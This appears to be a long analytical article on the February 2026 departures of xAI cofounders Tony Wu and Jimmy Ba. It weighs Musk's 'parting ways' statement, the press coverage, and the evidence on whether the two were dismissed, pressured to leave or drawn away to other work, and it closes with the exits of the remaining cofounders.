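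Reuters at first reported that xAI had laid off some employees. This went further than Musk's statement that xAI had reorganized and parted ways with people, though it was a natural way to read it. A layoff is a dismissal in which the company abolishes the job, usually without any complaint about the employee. Musk's statement would also be true if employees had resigned because they disliked their new jobs.

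The Deep Dive went further, reporting in its headline that xAI "Confirms Layoffs" as half its founding team departs. Musk had confirmed departures but not layoffs. Anyone who saw only the headline could easily have thought the layoffs included founders, although the article says that Wu and Ba announced their resignations.

A later version of the Reuters story mentions neither layoffs nor Musk's post. It relies on his speech at the all-hands meeting and says the changes came after Wu and Ba said they had resigned. Reuters may have dropped the claim of layoffs because it could not confirm it, or its editors may have replaced a short item about the post with a longer one about the meeting, as news agencies often do. The talk of layoffs seems to have been based on Musk's own wording, so it adds little to what he wrote.

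The later version, like Bloomberg Law, also puts the reorganization after the cofounders' exits. If that order is right, Musk's "some people" would have to mean people other than the cofounders, though he had probably decided on the plan before he announced it.

### "Push, not pull"

The technology site TechCrunch took Musk to mean that the exits had been "push, not pull", with xAI driving people out rather than losing them to something better. TechCrunch was skeptical of this account. Newser's *Musk Responds to a Mass Exodus at xAI* (2026) quotes its view that the comments "seem designed to control the narrative" by making the exits look necessary.

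Musk had a motive to say he had removed people. He was about to sell shares in the combined company to the public, and Nolan had warned that morning that the departures could "spook potential investors". Investors would probably worry less if he had removed some senior people than if they had chosen to leave. But Musk would have had the same motive if he really had removed them, so the motive is weak evidence about whether he did.

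TechCrunch also saw signs of "deeper tensions" in the departure of several engineers after the cofounders, and in the plans of at least three of them to start something together. Several engineers leaving at once fits almost any explanation, because engineers leave in groups after layoffs, after quarrels with management, and when a boss they liked has gone. The plans suggest, if anything, that the three were drawn to a new project, since starting a company is one of the most common reasons to leave a good job. They may also have been unhappy at xAI, but their plans aren't evidence of that.

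Wayt, in *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover*, based a similar reading on Musk's habits. Wayt wrote that when Musk concentrates on a problem, he tends to fire people or make them unhappy enough to leave. This seemed to Wayt to have happened again that week, when Tesla was also losing senior people.

Wayt's sentence covers both dismissals and pressured exits, and he did not say which applied to Wu or Ba. It is well supported as a generalization about Musk's companies, for example by the Starlink firings of 2018. It fits the xAI cofounders who left earlier less well, because Greg Yang fell ill and Igor Babuschkin left to start an investment firm. Given his record, Musk is more likely to have pushed Wu and Ba out than the head of an ordinary company would be, but showing that he did would require evidence about the two men.

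### How "some people" became the cofounders

Musk named nobody in the post. Reporters supplied the names, mostly because news stories usually put the new statement first and the background after it, and that week the background always included the departures of Wu and Ba. The Wall Street Journal, for example, listed them among those leaving. The list was accurate whether they or xAI had made the decision, but in coverage of Musk's statement, readers can easily assume that the people listed are the ones he meant.

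Newser made the connection more directly, reporting in its opening sentence that Musk said "the recent exodus at xAI was necessary" and not a sign of dissatisfaction. Musk wrote that the reorganization had required parting with some people. He did not say the whole exodus was necessary, and he did not mention dissatisfaction.

Some of the departures that Newser goes on to describe came before the reorganization. Yang had stepped back in January. Vahid Kazemi, a researcher, told NBC News that he quit just before SpaceX bought xAI, so he left before 2 February. By Musk's own dating, the reorganization came at least four days after that date. The post therefore can't explain everyone's departure, even if it does explain those of the two cofounders.

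The word "exodus" also causes some confusion. Like "brain drain", which Fortune used in March, it suggests that people chose to leave, while "laid off" suggests that the company dismissed them. Gairola's headline describes Musk addressing an "exodus" and then quotes him on the people xAI had to part with, so it suggests both.

Her article is more careful because it notes that Musk did not say whether the exits were voluntary. Drive Tesla Canada's *Elon Musk Announces xAI Reorganization After Co-Founder Exits and SpaceX Merger* and Curry's (2026) *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* make the same point. Curry adds that none of the six departed cofounders had shown hostility and that it was unclear whether a rival had hired Wu or Ba. These reports were among the least dramatic of the week and the most accurate on this question.

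Curry described Musk as addressing "the wave of co-founder and staff exits" and attributed Musk's remark about parting ways to both the all-hands meeting and the posts on X. Musk made that remark only on X, and combining it with his milder speech at the meeting makes it sound as though he told staff about dismissals.

The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* gives a narrower version, in which Musk said that "some departures" were part of the restructuring. That is close to what he wrote, but the article also misquotes him as saying "unfortunately we had to part with some people". The Decoder also publishes in German, so the sentence was probably translated into German and back. The change is small, but it makes the partings sound more like dismissals, because "we", the company, had to part with people, whereas Musk wrote that the reorganization "required" it.

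By March the two interpretations had diverged further. Reuters' *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* summarizes a Financial Times report on a "fresh wave of job cuts". Most readers would probably take "more" in the headline to mean that Musk had also ousted the founders who left earlier, though it could mean only that further founders were leaving.

On 28 March, The Next Web (2026) reported that the last two of Musk's eleven cofounders had left, and it treated all of the exits as voluntary. About two weeks earlier, press coverage had said that Musk had been ousting his cofounders. Wu and Ba had apparently said nothing new in the meantime.

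### Two readings of one sentence

Musk's phrase "some people" could cover everyone who left around the time of the reorganization, including Wu and Ba, or only staff whom he had no reason to name. His sentence would be true if xAI had dismissed ten engineers in early February while Wu and Ba resigned for their own reasons. It would also be true if he had forced out the two cofounders and nobody else.

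The broad reading therefore needs the extra assumption that Musk was talking about the same people as everyone else. There is a decent case for this assumption. If a restaurant's two head chefs announce on Monday and Tuesday that they are leaving, and the owner writes on Wednesday that the new menu has unfortunately required parting ways with some staff, customers will assume he means the chefs. If he meant two dishwashers, he has misled them without writing anything false.

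Philosophers of language call this an implicature, something a speaker conveys without stating it. Listeners infer it by assuming that the remark is relevant to the conversation. A speaker can disown an implicature more easily than a plain statement, because he can reply that he never said it.

Musk wrote his statement the day after Ba's farewell. He could have excluded the cofounders by adding that Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba had chosen to move on, but he did not. His remark to the staff about people "better suited for the early stages of a company" also fits founders better than engineers who joined a year ago.

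The best argument for the narrow reading is that Wu had already said publicly that he had resigned. If Musk meant to include Wu, he came close to contradicting him two days later, in front of the same audience, while wishing him well. Musk could also have meant many other people. The Deep Dive counted at least ten engineers who had announced their exits in the previous week, and a company that merges its teams often ends up with more managers than it needs.

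Musk may also have meant only one of the two cofounders. Ba never publicly said that he resigned, so Musk's statement could apply to him without contradicting his farewell. This possibility is easy to overlook because most coverage treated the two men as a pair.

The broad reading, that Musk's sentence included the cofounders Wu and Ba, is somewhat more likely to be what he wanted people to think. He knew what his readers had in mind, and he doesn't seem to have corrected the reports that connected his sentence with the cofounders. But many of those reports implied more than this reading proves. Even if Musk meant Wu and Ba, he may not have fired them, because "required" covers pressured exits as well as dismissals.

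### Reactions on X and the Thinking Machines comparison

Musk's supporters praised him on X for making a hard decision, assuming that the decision had been his. His post left that unclear. Critics were more inclined to think that people had chosen to leave and that he was taking credit for their departures.

One critic, the technology commentator Dare Obasanjo, compared Musk's post with the disputed exits at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. In January 2026 Murati announced that her company had parted ways with its own chief technology officer, Barret Zoph. Soon afterwards OpenAI announced that it was rehiring Zoph and two of his colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. Accounts conflicted over whether Murati had fired Zoph or he had already been planning to leave.

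The comparison with Thinking Machines is good in one respect, because "parting ways" lets an employer appear to have made the decision when someone is leaving anyway. But Murati named Zoph and made her announcement before OpenAI made its own. Musk named nobody and wrote only after Wu and Ba had announced their exits, and no new employer gave a different account of the departures. The earlier case shows that the phrase can conceal a dispute, but it isn't evidence of one at xAI.

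The financial incentives were different too. Fortune (2026) explained that researchers may see stock options in a young laboratory like Thinking Machines as riskier than options at Google, Meta or the more established AI companies. Google and Meta were also offering large stock grants that researchers could turn into cash, sometimes within months. These incentives to leave were probably weaker at xAI in February, since its shareholders now held SpaceX stock.

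Farewell posts had become so familiar that other users, who had never worked at xAI, joked that they were leaving too. The jokes point to a minor weakness in the reporting, which relied largely on people's own posts to count departing staff. Newser noted that xAI had not confirmed that the seven or more technical employees it mentioned had worked there or had left. There is no particular reason to doubt those seven, but nobody outside the company could say how many people had left or how many of those had left by choice.

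### What reporters got when they asked

xAI could have cleared up much of this with a short statement, but it seems not to have given one. Its representatives did not immediately respond when Nolan asked about the departures for her article of 11 February. Fortune got no immediate response in March either. "Did not immediately respond" often means only that a reporter had a deadline in a few hours, so a single case tells us little. By March, however, the company had had a month to explain what Musk meant.

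Reuters tried to reach Ba through X for comment on a Financial Times report that he had resigned after tensions over the performance of xAI's models. He did not immediately reply. Musk had not yet posted his explanation, so Reuters was not asking whether Musk had parted ways with Ba. No outlet appears to have published an answer to that question from Ba or Wu.

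## Other explanations: former staff on money, work and safety

Wu and Ba have said little about their exits, so most of the other explanations come from former colleagues or from the terms of the SpaceX deal. Former employees complained about the hours, the lack of original work and the neglect of safety, while commentators pointed to the money. Much of this is believable as a description of xAI, but it doesn't explain as well why two cofounders left a day apart, because most of the employees who complained had left before the reorganization.

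### Long hours

Vahid Kazemi worked briefly at xAI on models that handle images or sound as well as text. He told NBC News that "the working hours are crazy", about 12 hours a day, and that the job also took up weekends and holidays. In his farewell post he gave a different reason for leaving, that "all AI labs are building the exact same thing, and it's boring".

Kazemi spoke under his own name, and his account of the hours fits others. A speaker at the all-hands advertised the work as "a grind", and Greg Yang had linked his illness to overwork. Shayan Salehian, who left in the same period after more than seven years at Twitter, X and xAI, wrote approvingly that he had learned "maniacal urgency" from Musk.

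Kazemi posted his farewell on 10 February, the same day as Ba, but he had resigned a week before SpaceX announced the merger, so around 26 January. Dating his exit by his post puts it about two weeks late, in the week of the reorganization. He left too early for the reorganization to explain his exit, but this doesn't contradict Musk, whose claim covered only "some people".

Kazemi's testimony is weak evidence about Wu and Ba. They had been at xAI for almost three years, presumably working long hours throughout, and Wu wrote that he would miss the "warrooms". But exhaustion builds up, and someone who has worked such hours for three years might decide to leave when his company is sold or his team is reorganized.

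### "Stuck in the catch-up phase"

Two other former employees spoke anonymously to the technology site The Verge for *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), published on 13 February. The first had left earlier in the year and feared retaliation. He felt that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase", releasing new versions very quickly but never making a large advance on OpenAI or Anthropic. The second, who had also left before the reorganization, complained that xAI took almost no risks. "If something hasn't been done before we're not going to do it," he said.

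If the former staff are right that xAI already works fast but has few ideas of its own, Musk may have been wrong to think it needed a reorganization "to improve speed of execution".

But the first source also partly supported Musk's account. The source said that xAI's leaders disagreed about which features to prioritize, that infighting sometimes stalled progress, and that staff made many release decisions in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. That sounds like a bad way to run a company of several hundred people. Putting one person in charge of each product, as Musk did in February, is a reasonable remedy.

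Ba led research, so the complaint about catching up could explain his departure whether he resigned or was dismissed. He may have been frustrated that xAI wasn't attempting anything new. Musk may equally have blamed him for the lack of results, which would fit the tensions that the Financial Times reported.

TBPN Digest's *xAI reorganizes and loses half its founding team* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, suggests that xAI was moving away from research towards computing power and infrastructure, and that this did not appeal to researchers on the founding team. Musk's talk of satellite factories on the moon makes such a shift plausible. The claim about the researchers is a guess, since neither Wu nor Ba has complained publicly about such a change.

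### Safety and the sexualized images

Both of Field's sources also said xAI neglected safety. The first called safety "a dead org at xAI" and said the company had let its safety team go, which left little review of its models beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. The second said engineers released changes straight to users and that for a long time no human reviewed them. He believed Musk saw safety as censorship and therefore wanted a "more unhinged" model.

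These complaints came after the scandal over Grok's nonconsensual sexualized images of people. SpaceX later told investors about allegations that some of the images represented children, as Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters in April. It warned that regulators could shut it out of some markets, which had already happened. By December 2025 it had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about such images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

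The first source told Field that many people at xAI were disillusioned by the sexual content and the disregard for safety. Some of them may well have left for those reasons. This is compatible with Musk's account, because he could have removed some people to speed up the company while others quit.

The Decoder used the interviews to explain the "founder exodus", but Field did not identify either source as a founder or quote either on why Wu or Ba left. The explanation is especially hard to apply to Ba, who led safety at xAI. If the company had neglected safety, he was either partly responsible or unable to get his way. He could have resigned because he was unable to get his way, but there is no hint of that in his farewell post.

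### The engineer who says Ba fired him

In June 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned public offering, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. xAI dismissed him long before the February departures.

According to the complaint, as reported in *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (Bellan, 2026), Kim had planned to present his safety findings to xAI's leaders in the week of 15 September 2025. He says Ba instead called him into a meeting and dismissed him. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) also dates the dismissal to September 2025. That was almost five months before the reorganization and some months before the scandal over sexualized images.

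xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment from TechCrunch, where Bellan's article appeared, or from Reuters, whose report is reprinted in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

Kim blames his supervisor, Ba, not Musk. According to his complaint, Musk told xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, but Ba ignored him. The complaint also alleges that Ba once told Kim "AI will kill us all anyway" and said he would rather release an unsafe model than a poor one. These are the claims of a former subordinate who is seeking damages. Bellan asked Ba for comment, but her article contains no reply.

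If the complaint is even roughly accurate, Ba probably did not leave xAI to protest its neglect of safety. The complaint also alleges that Musk had to step in around August 2025, when Ba tried to avoid tests that European law required for a new coding model. If so, the two men clashed about six months before Ba left.

Kim's description of Musk is hard to reconcile with that of Field's second source, who said Musk himself wanted fewer restraints. Both could be partly right, since Musk could have insisted on legally required tests and still wanted a ruder chatbot. Kim's lawyers may also have found it useful to show that Ba was defying his own boss.

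The wording of Kim's exit is more relevant to the February departures than his views on safety. According to the complaint, Ba told him they should "go [their] separate ways", which is close to Musk's "parting ways". On 3 October Kim wrote on X, "September was my last month at xAI!", and described his team's work with pride. The opening of the post doesn't suggest a dismissal. If his account in court is true, xAI had fired him before he announced his exit in much the same way as Ba did four months later. In that case, Kim's post is an example from xAI of how little a phrase like "last day" reveals about whether someone quit or was fired, though it doesn't show that Musk fired Ba.

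### Cash or SpaceX shares

Employees of a private company can own shares worth millions and still struggle to buy a house, because they usually can't sell the shares freely. A public offering creates a market for those shares. By February, xAI employees could expect an offering within months, and the merger also offered them cash sooner.

Under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), dated 31 January, any current or former employee, contractor or director of xAI except Musk could choose $75.46 a share in cash for some or all of their vested shares (those already earned, usually by staying long enough). They had until the evening of 27 February to choose. Early reports made the offer sound more exclusive. Citing one source, Wang (2026) reported in *Exclusive-SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says* that it was limited to "some xAI executives".

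For example, an engineer with 100,000 vested shares and 50,000 unvested ones could take about $7.5 million in cash for the vested shares, before tax, or exchange them for 14,330 SpaceX shares. After the later five-for-one split, those would become 71,650 shares, worth about $9.7 million at the $135 price in SpaceX's June prospectus. If she resigned, she would keep the cash or SpaceX shares but would normally lose her unvested shares, worth $3.8 million at the merger price.

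The merger terms valued a SpaceX share at about $527, but SpaceX had been aiming for only $421 in a sale of existing shares in December, according to The Decoder's *Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO*. At that price, the SpaceX stock exchanged for each xAI share would have been worth about $60, so anyone who doubted the new valuation had a good reason to take cash instead. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) mentions evidence that some staff did, and adds that xAI reportedly paid them out of its own money.

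The offer was real and people used it, but the idea that it caused the departures is a guess. TBPN Digest, which also gets Ba's name wrong, describes a choice between taking cash at once and keeping SpaceX stock while staying for the next phase. Under the agreement, however, employees who stayed could take cash, and former employees could take cash or stock. If anything, someone with shares due to vest later in February did better by waiting until the deadline before resigning.

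Leaving could also be expensive. At the end of January, holders of about 45 million xAI shares could still lose them, mostly through not having vested. At the merger price these shares were worth about $3.4 billion. Nearly all were in a class with extra votes, which companies often reserve for founders and early staff, so some probably belonged to cofounders. (Kim is asking the court to restore stock that he forfeited, according to LeoDex's *xAI Engineer Sues Elon Musk Over Grok Safety Warnings and Wrongful Termination*.)

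The merger therefore made leaving easier to afford, but people still needed a reason to go, and the reorganization could have been that reason. An engineer with a mortgage and no savings may accept a new boss she dislikes, but with $7 million she can afford to quit. In that case the reorganization would have led to her departure, as Musk says, and the money would also have mattered, as the commentators say.

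It is not public whether Wu or Ba took the cash. As cofounders they probably had enough vested stock to live on for the rest of their lives, so neither needed to stay for the salary. But the same was probably true of the cofounders who did not leave that week. One of them, Guodong Zhang, accepted a product group in February. *Three xAI Co-Founders Launch Epochal With $100 Million* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November he had put $100 million of his own money into Epochal, the forecasting company he runs.

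### Slower growth inside a giant

Kazemi also suggested that the merger had put people off. He told NBC News that many had realized xAI was "not going to be a high-growth company", because a small laboratory would grow much faster than "a trillion-dollar space company".

The arithmetic partly supports him. SpaceX's other businesses made up four-fifths of the merged company's value, so if xAI doubled in value and nothing else changed, an employee's shares would rise by only 20%, whereas before the merger they would have doubled. For employees' shares to become worth ten times as much, a laboratory worth $1 billion has to reach $10 billion, while the merged company would have to reach $12.5 trillion.

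But xAI was already large before the merger. The deal valued it at $250 billion, so a separate xAI would have needed to reach $2.5 trillion for the same tenfold gain. Anyone who wanted the growth of a tiny company had a reason to leave long before February. Small laboratories also fail often, so their shares appeal most to people who are already rich. Those who left kept their vested SpaceX stock, so slower growth reduced only the value of the shares they would have earned by staying.

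Kazemi was speculating about other people, because he had resigned before the merger became public. He may have left partly on a hunch, since he told NBC News that he had expected xAI to merge with Tesla.

This explanation fits the timing of Wu's and Ba's exits, about a week after the merger, better than the complaints about hours or safety do. It also fits Wu's remark about what small teams can now achieve. But neither man mentioned the merger, and Ba gave no sign of wanting to work somewhere smaller. The explanation conflicts with Musk's account if he meant to include the two men.

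### Companies founded by departing staff

Several of the people who left, including Kazemi and Salehian, said they were starting something new. Kazemi's reason was that he thought there was "room for more creativity" in AI. Field reports that a third former employee told his followers he wanted to build something to speed up science.

The most developed of these plans in February was Nuraline, which a former employee was launching with other people from xAI. He wrote that he had seen at xAI how to make steady progress on any problem with a measurable goal, and that AI systems should keep learning after their initial training. Nuraline's product follows from that idea. According to startups.gallery's *Nuraline*, it is an AI agent that runs inside a customer's own system, reads that system's activity records and users' feedback, and turns the faults it finds into new tests and improvements.

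Someone who left to start a company may still have been dismissed. He could have lost his job in the reorganization, then started a company he had been thinking about for years, and he would have good reason to mention only the company. Not everyone who left had a new project. Ayush Jaiswal, an engineer, wrote on 6 February that it had been his last week and that he would spend a few months with his family and tinkering with AI, as quoted in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk implies xAI staff were pushed out, not poached*.

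It is also unclear how much money from the merger went into the new companies. Field wrote only that employees with shares "ostensibly" had more money to fund their own ideas. The Decoder, summarizing Field's article, said several of them were already using money from the merger to start companies. When Field's article appeared, staff still had two weeks to choose between cash and stock, so few, if any, could have spent that money.

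RadixArk shows that people were leaving xAI to found companies independently of its merger with SpaceX. Ying Sheng, a former xAI engineer, runs the company, which grew out of SGLang, a free program that helps companies run AI models efficiently. RadixArk became publicly known in August 2025, half a year before SpaceX bought xAI, according to TechCrunch's *Sources: project SGLang spins out as RadixArk*. In May 2026 it announced that it had raised $100 million at a $400 million valuation. Its backers included an xAI cofounder, whom *RadixArk Launches With $100 Million In Seed Funding* (Chowdhry, 2026) does not name.

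## Were Wu and Ba dismissed, or did they resign?

According to press reports, both men had lost some of their responsibilities before they left, so the best single explanation is that each resigned under pressure. The case for this is stronger for Wu, who said he resigned. A dismissal would explain Ba's departure nearly as well.

### Wu loses teams to Zhang

Wu's position at xAI looked secure in late 2025. He had begun reporting directly to Musk, according to Business Insider's *Here are the key xAI figures who have departed* (2026), and in November The Information listed him and Guodong Zhang among xAI's most important figures.

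His position soon weakened. Business Insider reported that a reorganization several weeks before his exit had moved some of his teams to Zhang. The reorganization probably happened in January, about two months after The Information ranked the two men together.

How much this affected Wu's work depends on which teams moved. In pre-training, a network gains general knowledge by learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In post-training, engineers adjust that network with example answers, human ratings and problems whose solutions a program can check, so that it follows instructions and reasons better. Reasoning work is mostly post-training. Wu could have lost pre-training staff and still done his main job, but without post-training engineers he would have had few people to carry out his ideas.

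A company that plans to dismiss a manager may move his teams first so that their work continues. Losing teams is also a common reason to resign. Wu may also have told Musk in January that he wanted to start something of his own, then spent his last weeks handing over his staff. Several weeks is about as long as a handover takes. But Wu wrote on 9 February that he had resigned "today", which fits badly with notice given in January unless he meant that it was his last day.

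### The closed Slack account

Business Insider also reported that xAI had deactivated Wu's account on the messaging service Slack shortly before his post. This is consistent with either a firing or a resignation. Companies often cut off employees' access while a manager is still telling them they are fired, but they also close the accounts of people who resign. An AI lab has a good reason to do so quickly, since a departing researcher could copy code or results for a rival.

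The timing shows only that xAI knew about Wu's exit before the public did. If Wu emailed his resignation before he lost access, he resigned in every sense. If he lost access first, his resignation probably formalized a decision that Musk had already made. Business Insider's report fits either order, and the actual order isn't public.

### Ba's shrinking job

Accounts of Ba's job differ. Nolan described him as leading research and safety in February 2026. Business Insider says he "previously oversaw the startup's AI tutoring efforts", and it reported separately that he had managed a large part of the company until late 2025. These accounts are consistent if Ba kept research and safety, or at least the title, after losing many of his other responsibilities.

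Devin Kim says in his lawsuit that Ba fired him in September 2025. If that is accurate, Ba could still fire people then. Ba probably lost most of his duties between October and December, a few months after the clash with Musk over safety tests that the complaint places in August.

Tutoring is the only one of those duties with a known new owner, Diego Pasini. As for the rest, the likeliest recipients are Wu and Zhang, the two men Musk had promoted. In that case Wu gained from Ba's demotion shortly before Zhang gained from Wu's. (Zhang left in March, after reportedly losing his own main duties.)

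### The Financial Times report of tensions

According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that Ba's resignation followed tensions within the technical team over demands to improve the performance of xAI's models. "Followed" gives only the order of events. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk Loses Half of his xAI Founding Team* said the tensions had "triggered" the resignation, and the summary at the top of the article extended this claim to both Wu and Ba, although the report as Reuters relayed it concerned only Ba.

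Other reporting also suggests that Musk was unhappy with the models. Wayt wrote in The Information that he had reported on Musk's dissatisfaction with Grok's progress the week before the exits, and so expected more senior staff to leave. Ba led research, so he would have been an obvious person for Musk to blame.

But the tensions don't show whether Musk or Ba decided that Ba should leave. Musk may have decided that Ba couldn't deliver better models, or Ba may have decided that Musk's demands were unreasonable. Reuters calls Ba's exit a resignation, which would suggest that the decision was his, but it used the same word for both Wu and Ba based on their posts. The word may not have come from the Financial Times' sources.

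Ba left about two months after losing duties, and that timing is also ambiguous. If he resigned over the demotion, he might have been expected to leave sooner, though he had a reason to wait if he knew a merger was coming. Musk could equally have given him one more chance and removed him when the models still disappointed.

### What the other farewells suggest about Ba

Business Insider lists ten people who announced their departures in February, including the two cofounders. Five of them, among them Wu and the engineer Rahul Ravishankar, presented leaving as their own decision or mentioned a plan. Ravishankar called it "one of the hardest decisions" he had ever made.

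The other five, as Business Insider quotes or paraphrases them, said only that they had left or that it was their last day. All five, including Ba, announced their departures between 9 and 12 February, the days around the reorganization. Simon Zhai, another of the five, had joined in October and wrote "Today is my last day at xAI" the day before Ba wrote nearly the same thing.

If xAI dismissed any of the ten, these five are the most likely. The evidence is thin because ten people are a small sample and Business Insider gives only parts of their posts. Andrew Ma, one of the five, would also have been an odd person to dismiss for a company trying to speed up, because his LinkedIn profile described him as "solely responsible" for writing a new version of X's user search. Still, the pattern makes it slightly more likely that Ba was dismissed than his wording alone would.

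### One reorganization or two?

Musk wrote on 11 February that xAI had reorganized "a few days ago", but Business Insider reported that Wu had lost his teams in a change several weeks before 9 February. The dates don't match, so either these were separate reorganizations or Musk was dating the last step of a longer one.

People's final assignments suggest that the changes were separate. At the all-hands, the main Grok group, under Aman Madaan, claimed the reasoning work, while Zhang took charge of Imagine. If Zhang had received Wu's reasoning engineers in January, he apparently lost them within weeks, and a single plan would probably not have moved the same people twice. This argument fails if the teams Zhang received did not work on reasoning.

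It is also plausible that the changes were all part of one long reorganization. xAI had first scheduled the all-hands for the week of 2 February. If Musk meant to present the new structure then, he must have been working on it in January, and giving Wu's teams to Zhang may have been an early part of it.

Two reorganizations seem somewhat more likely than one, and this weakens Musk's explanation of the exits. If there were two, Wu lost his teams in January, and the February reorganization at most removed what was left of his job. This would also help explain why Bloomberg Law described Musk as restructuring xAI after the cofounders left, since he could have moved Wu's teams in January and then divided up the remaining work once both men had decided to go.

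The dates fit Musk's account less well in Ba's case. Ba lost most of his duties in late 2025, so the reorganization, which took place a few days before 11 February, can't explain that loss. He could still have lost responsibility for research and safety in the February changes, since nobody presented a team for either at the all-hands.

### Comparing dismissal, pressured exit and pull

The Information later reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok had left since the merger through "layoffs, firings and voluntary departures", so all three kinds of exit were plausible at xAI. It also reported that Meta and Thinking Machines had hired some of xAI's staff. By mid-March, according to Reuters, "fixers" whom Musk had brought in from SpaceX and Tesla to audit xAI had let several employees go over the quality of their work.

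It is therefore reasonable to treat the three explanations as equally likely at first, then estimate how often each would produce the known facts. The percentages below are guesses about Wu's departure, meant to show which facts matter most.

| Fact about Wu | If dismissed | If pressured | If pulled away |
|---|---|---|---|
| He lost teams several weeks earlier | 50% | 60% | 15% |
| xAI closed his Slack account shortly before his post | 90% | 70% | 70% |
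| He wrote "I resigned" | 15% | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying down each column gives 0.0675 for dismissal, 0.21 for a pressured exit and 0.0525 for pull. Dividing each by their sum, 0.33, gives probabilities of about 64% for a pressured exit, 20% for dismissal and 16% for pull.

The Slack account is the most dramatic detail in the coverage of Wu's exit, but it raises the probability of dismissal by only about three points, from 17%. The loss of his teams counts against pull, because people who leave for something better usually still have their teams a month earlier. The 15% leaves some room for a handover.

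Most of the doubt concerns Wu's statement that he resigned, since xAI may have let him resign instead of firing him. If half of dismissed cofounders would write "I resigned", the probability of dismissal rises to 46%, slightly above the 43% for a pressured exit. Anyone who thinks Musk fired Wu has to assume something like this, which isn't absurd.

The same method is less useful for Ba, because his facts are harder to separate. He may have lost his duties because of the tensions over model performance, so counting both at full weight could use the same evidence twice. The lost duties and the tensions fit a dismissal and a pressured exit about equally well. They fit pull poorly, though it remains possible because every laboratory that trails its rivals has some tension over performance. Ba never claimed to have resigned, and such a claim was the main evidence against a dismissal in Wu's case.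 A pressured exit is still perhaps a little more likely for Ba than a dismissal, mainly because he stayed for weeks after his job had shrunk and left on terms friendly enough for a warm post.

The best evidence that Musk dismissed both men is how close together they left. An executive removing two people from a new structure would naturally tell them both just before presenting it, and Wu and Ba announced their exits on the night before the all-hands and on the day itself. But Ba had been Wu's doctoral adviser, and two friends who had both lost duties could easily have agreed to leave together. They may also have known that the all-hands was coming and preferred not to attend.

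Wu was probably still drawn away in part by the prospect of other work. His remark about small teams suggests that he wanted to work differently, and someone who wants that is more likely to resign when his boss gives his staff to a colleague. Ba's farewell contains nothing as specific. If either man had already signed an offer from a rival by then, it would be considerably more likely that he was drawn away.

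### How both statements could be true

Wu's "I resigned" and Musk's "required parting ways" could both be true. In one hypothetical sequence, Musk decides in January to have Zhang run more of the model training and tells Wu that he can stay with a smaller group. After a few weeks, Wu concludes that he would rather build something with ten people than fight for engineers at xAI, and he resigns. Musk could then say that the reorganization required parting ways with Wu, because it left no job that Wu would accept.

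In a harsher version, Musk tells Wu on Monday afternoon that the new structure has no place for him and lets him write a resignation letter. "I resigned" would be technically true, but it would have misled most readers of Wu's post. Musk's statement would be accurate and, if anything, tactful.

Many senior employees have contracts that let them resign for "good reason", which usually includes a large cut in their duties, and receive the same severance as if the company had fired them without cause. They normally have to object within a set period, often 90 days. It isn't public whether Wu or Ba had such a clause. If either did, and had lost his teams, he would have had a financial reason to resign formally within a few months, and his exit would have counted much like a dismissal under the contract.

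The two statements are also compatible if Musk's "some people" did not include Wu at all, and Ba's farewell leaves even less to reconcile.

### What would settle it

Few documents could settle the question, and most of them are private. The most useful for Wu would be his resignation message and Slack's record of when xAI closed his account. If he sent the message several hours before the account closed, a simple firing would be very unlikely. If the account closed first, "I resigned" would look like a polite way of saying he was fired.

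If the two men worked from xAI's offices in California, state law would also have required the company to handle a dismissal differently from a resignation. An employer there must give written notice to someone it discharges or lays off, but not to someone who quits. It must also pay a dismissed employee's final wages immediately, but has up to 72 hours to pay someone who quits without warning. Payroll records could therefore show how xAI classified each exit, but not whether Musk had pressed either man to resign.

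Severance agreements and stock records would help show whether Wu and Ba were pressured to leave. A payment for "good reason", or shares that vested early, would suggest that xAI accepted some responsibility for the exit. SpaceX was still a private company in February, so it did not have to file the public notice required of listed companies when certain top officers leave. Even for a listed company, neither cofounder was clearly senior enough in SpaceX to require one.

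Testimony may be the best way to learn whether Ba was dismissed or resigned. If Kim's lawsuit goes far enough, Kim's lawyers could question Ba under oath about his authority at xAI, when he lost it and how he came to leave. Musk could answer sooner by saying whether "some people" included Wu and Ba, and either of them could contradict him.

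## Did the reorganization make xAI faster?

Musk said he had reorganized xAI to make it faster, but ten months later, the reorganization probably hasn't done so. By early April, eight weeks after the all-hands, none of the four people Musk had put in charge of the new groups still held that job, and a SpaceX executive had redrawn the structure. Musk also missed both dates he set for catching up in coding. But so much else happened to xAI in 2026 that nobody can say how fast it would have been under the old structure.

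### The four group heads

Three of the four heads were cofounders, and all three left within seven weeks of the all-hands.

| Group | Head in February | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Grok main and voice | Aman Madaan | Moved in April to run the tools and data pipelines for building models |
| Coding | Manuel Kroiss | Left in late March |
| Imagine | Guodong Zhang | Announced his exit on 12 March, after losing his main duties |
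| Macrohard | Toby Pohlen | Left by mid-March |

Two cofounders who had not been given a group to lead also left. Zihang Dai left in the same week as Zhang, and Ross Nordeen, one of Musk's closest deputies, left on Friday 27 March, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Musk was then the only founder still at xAI.

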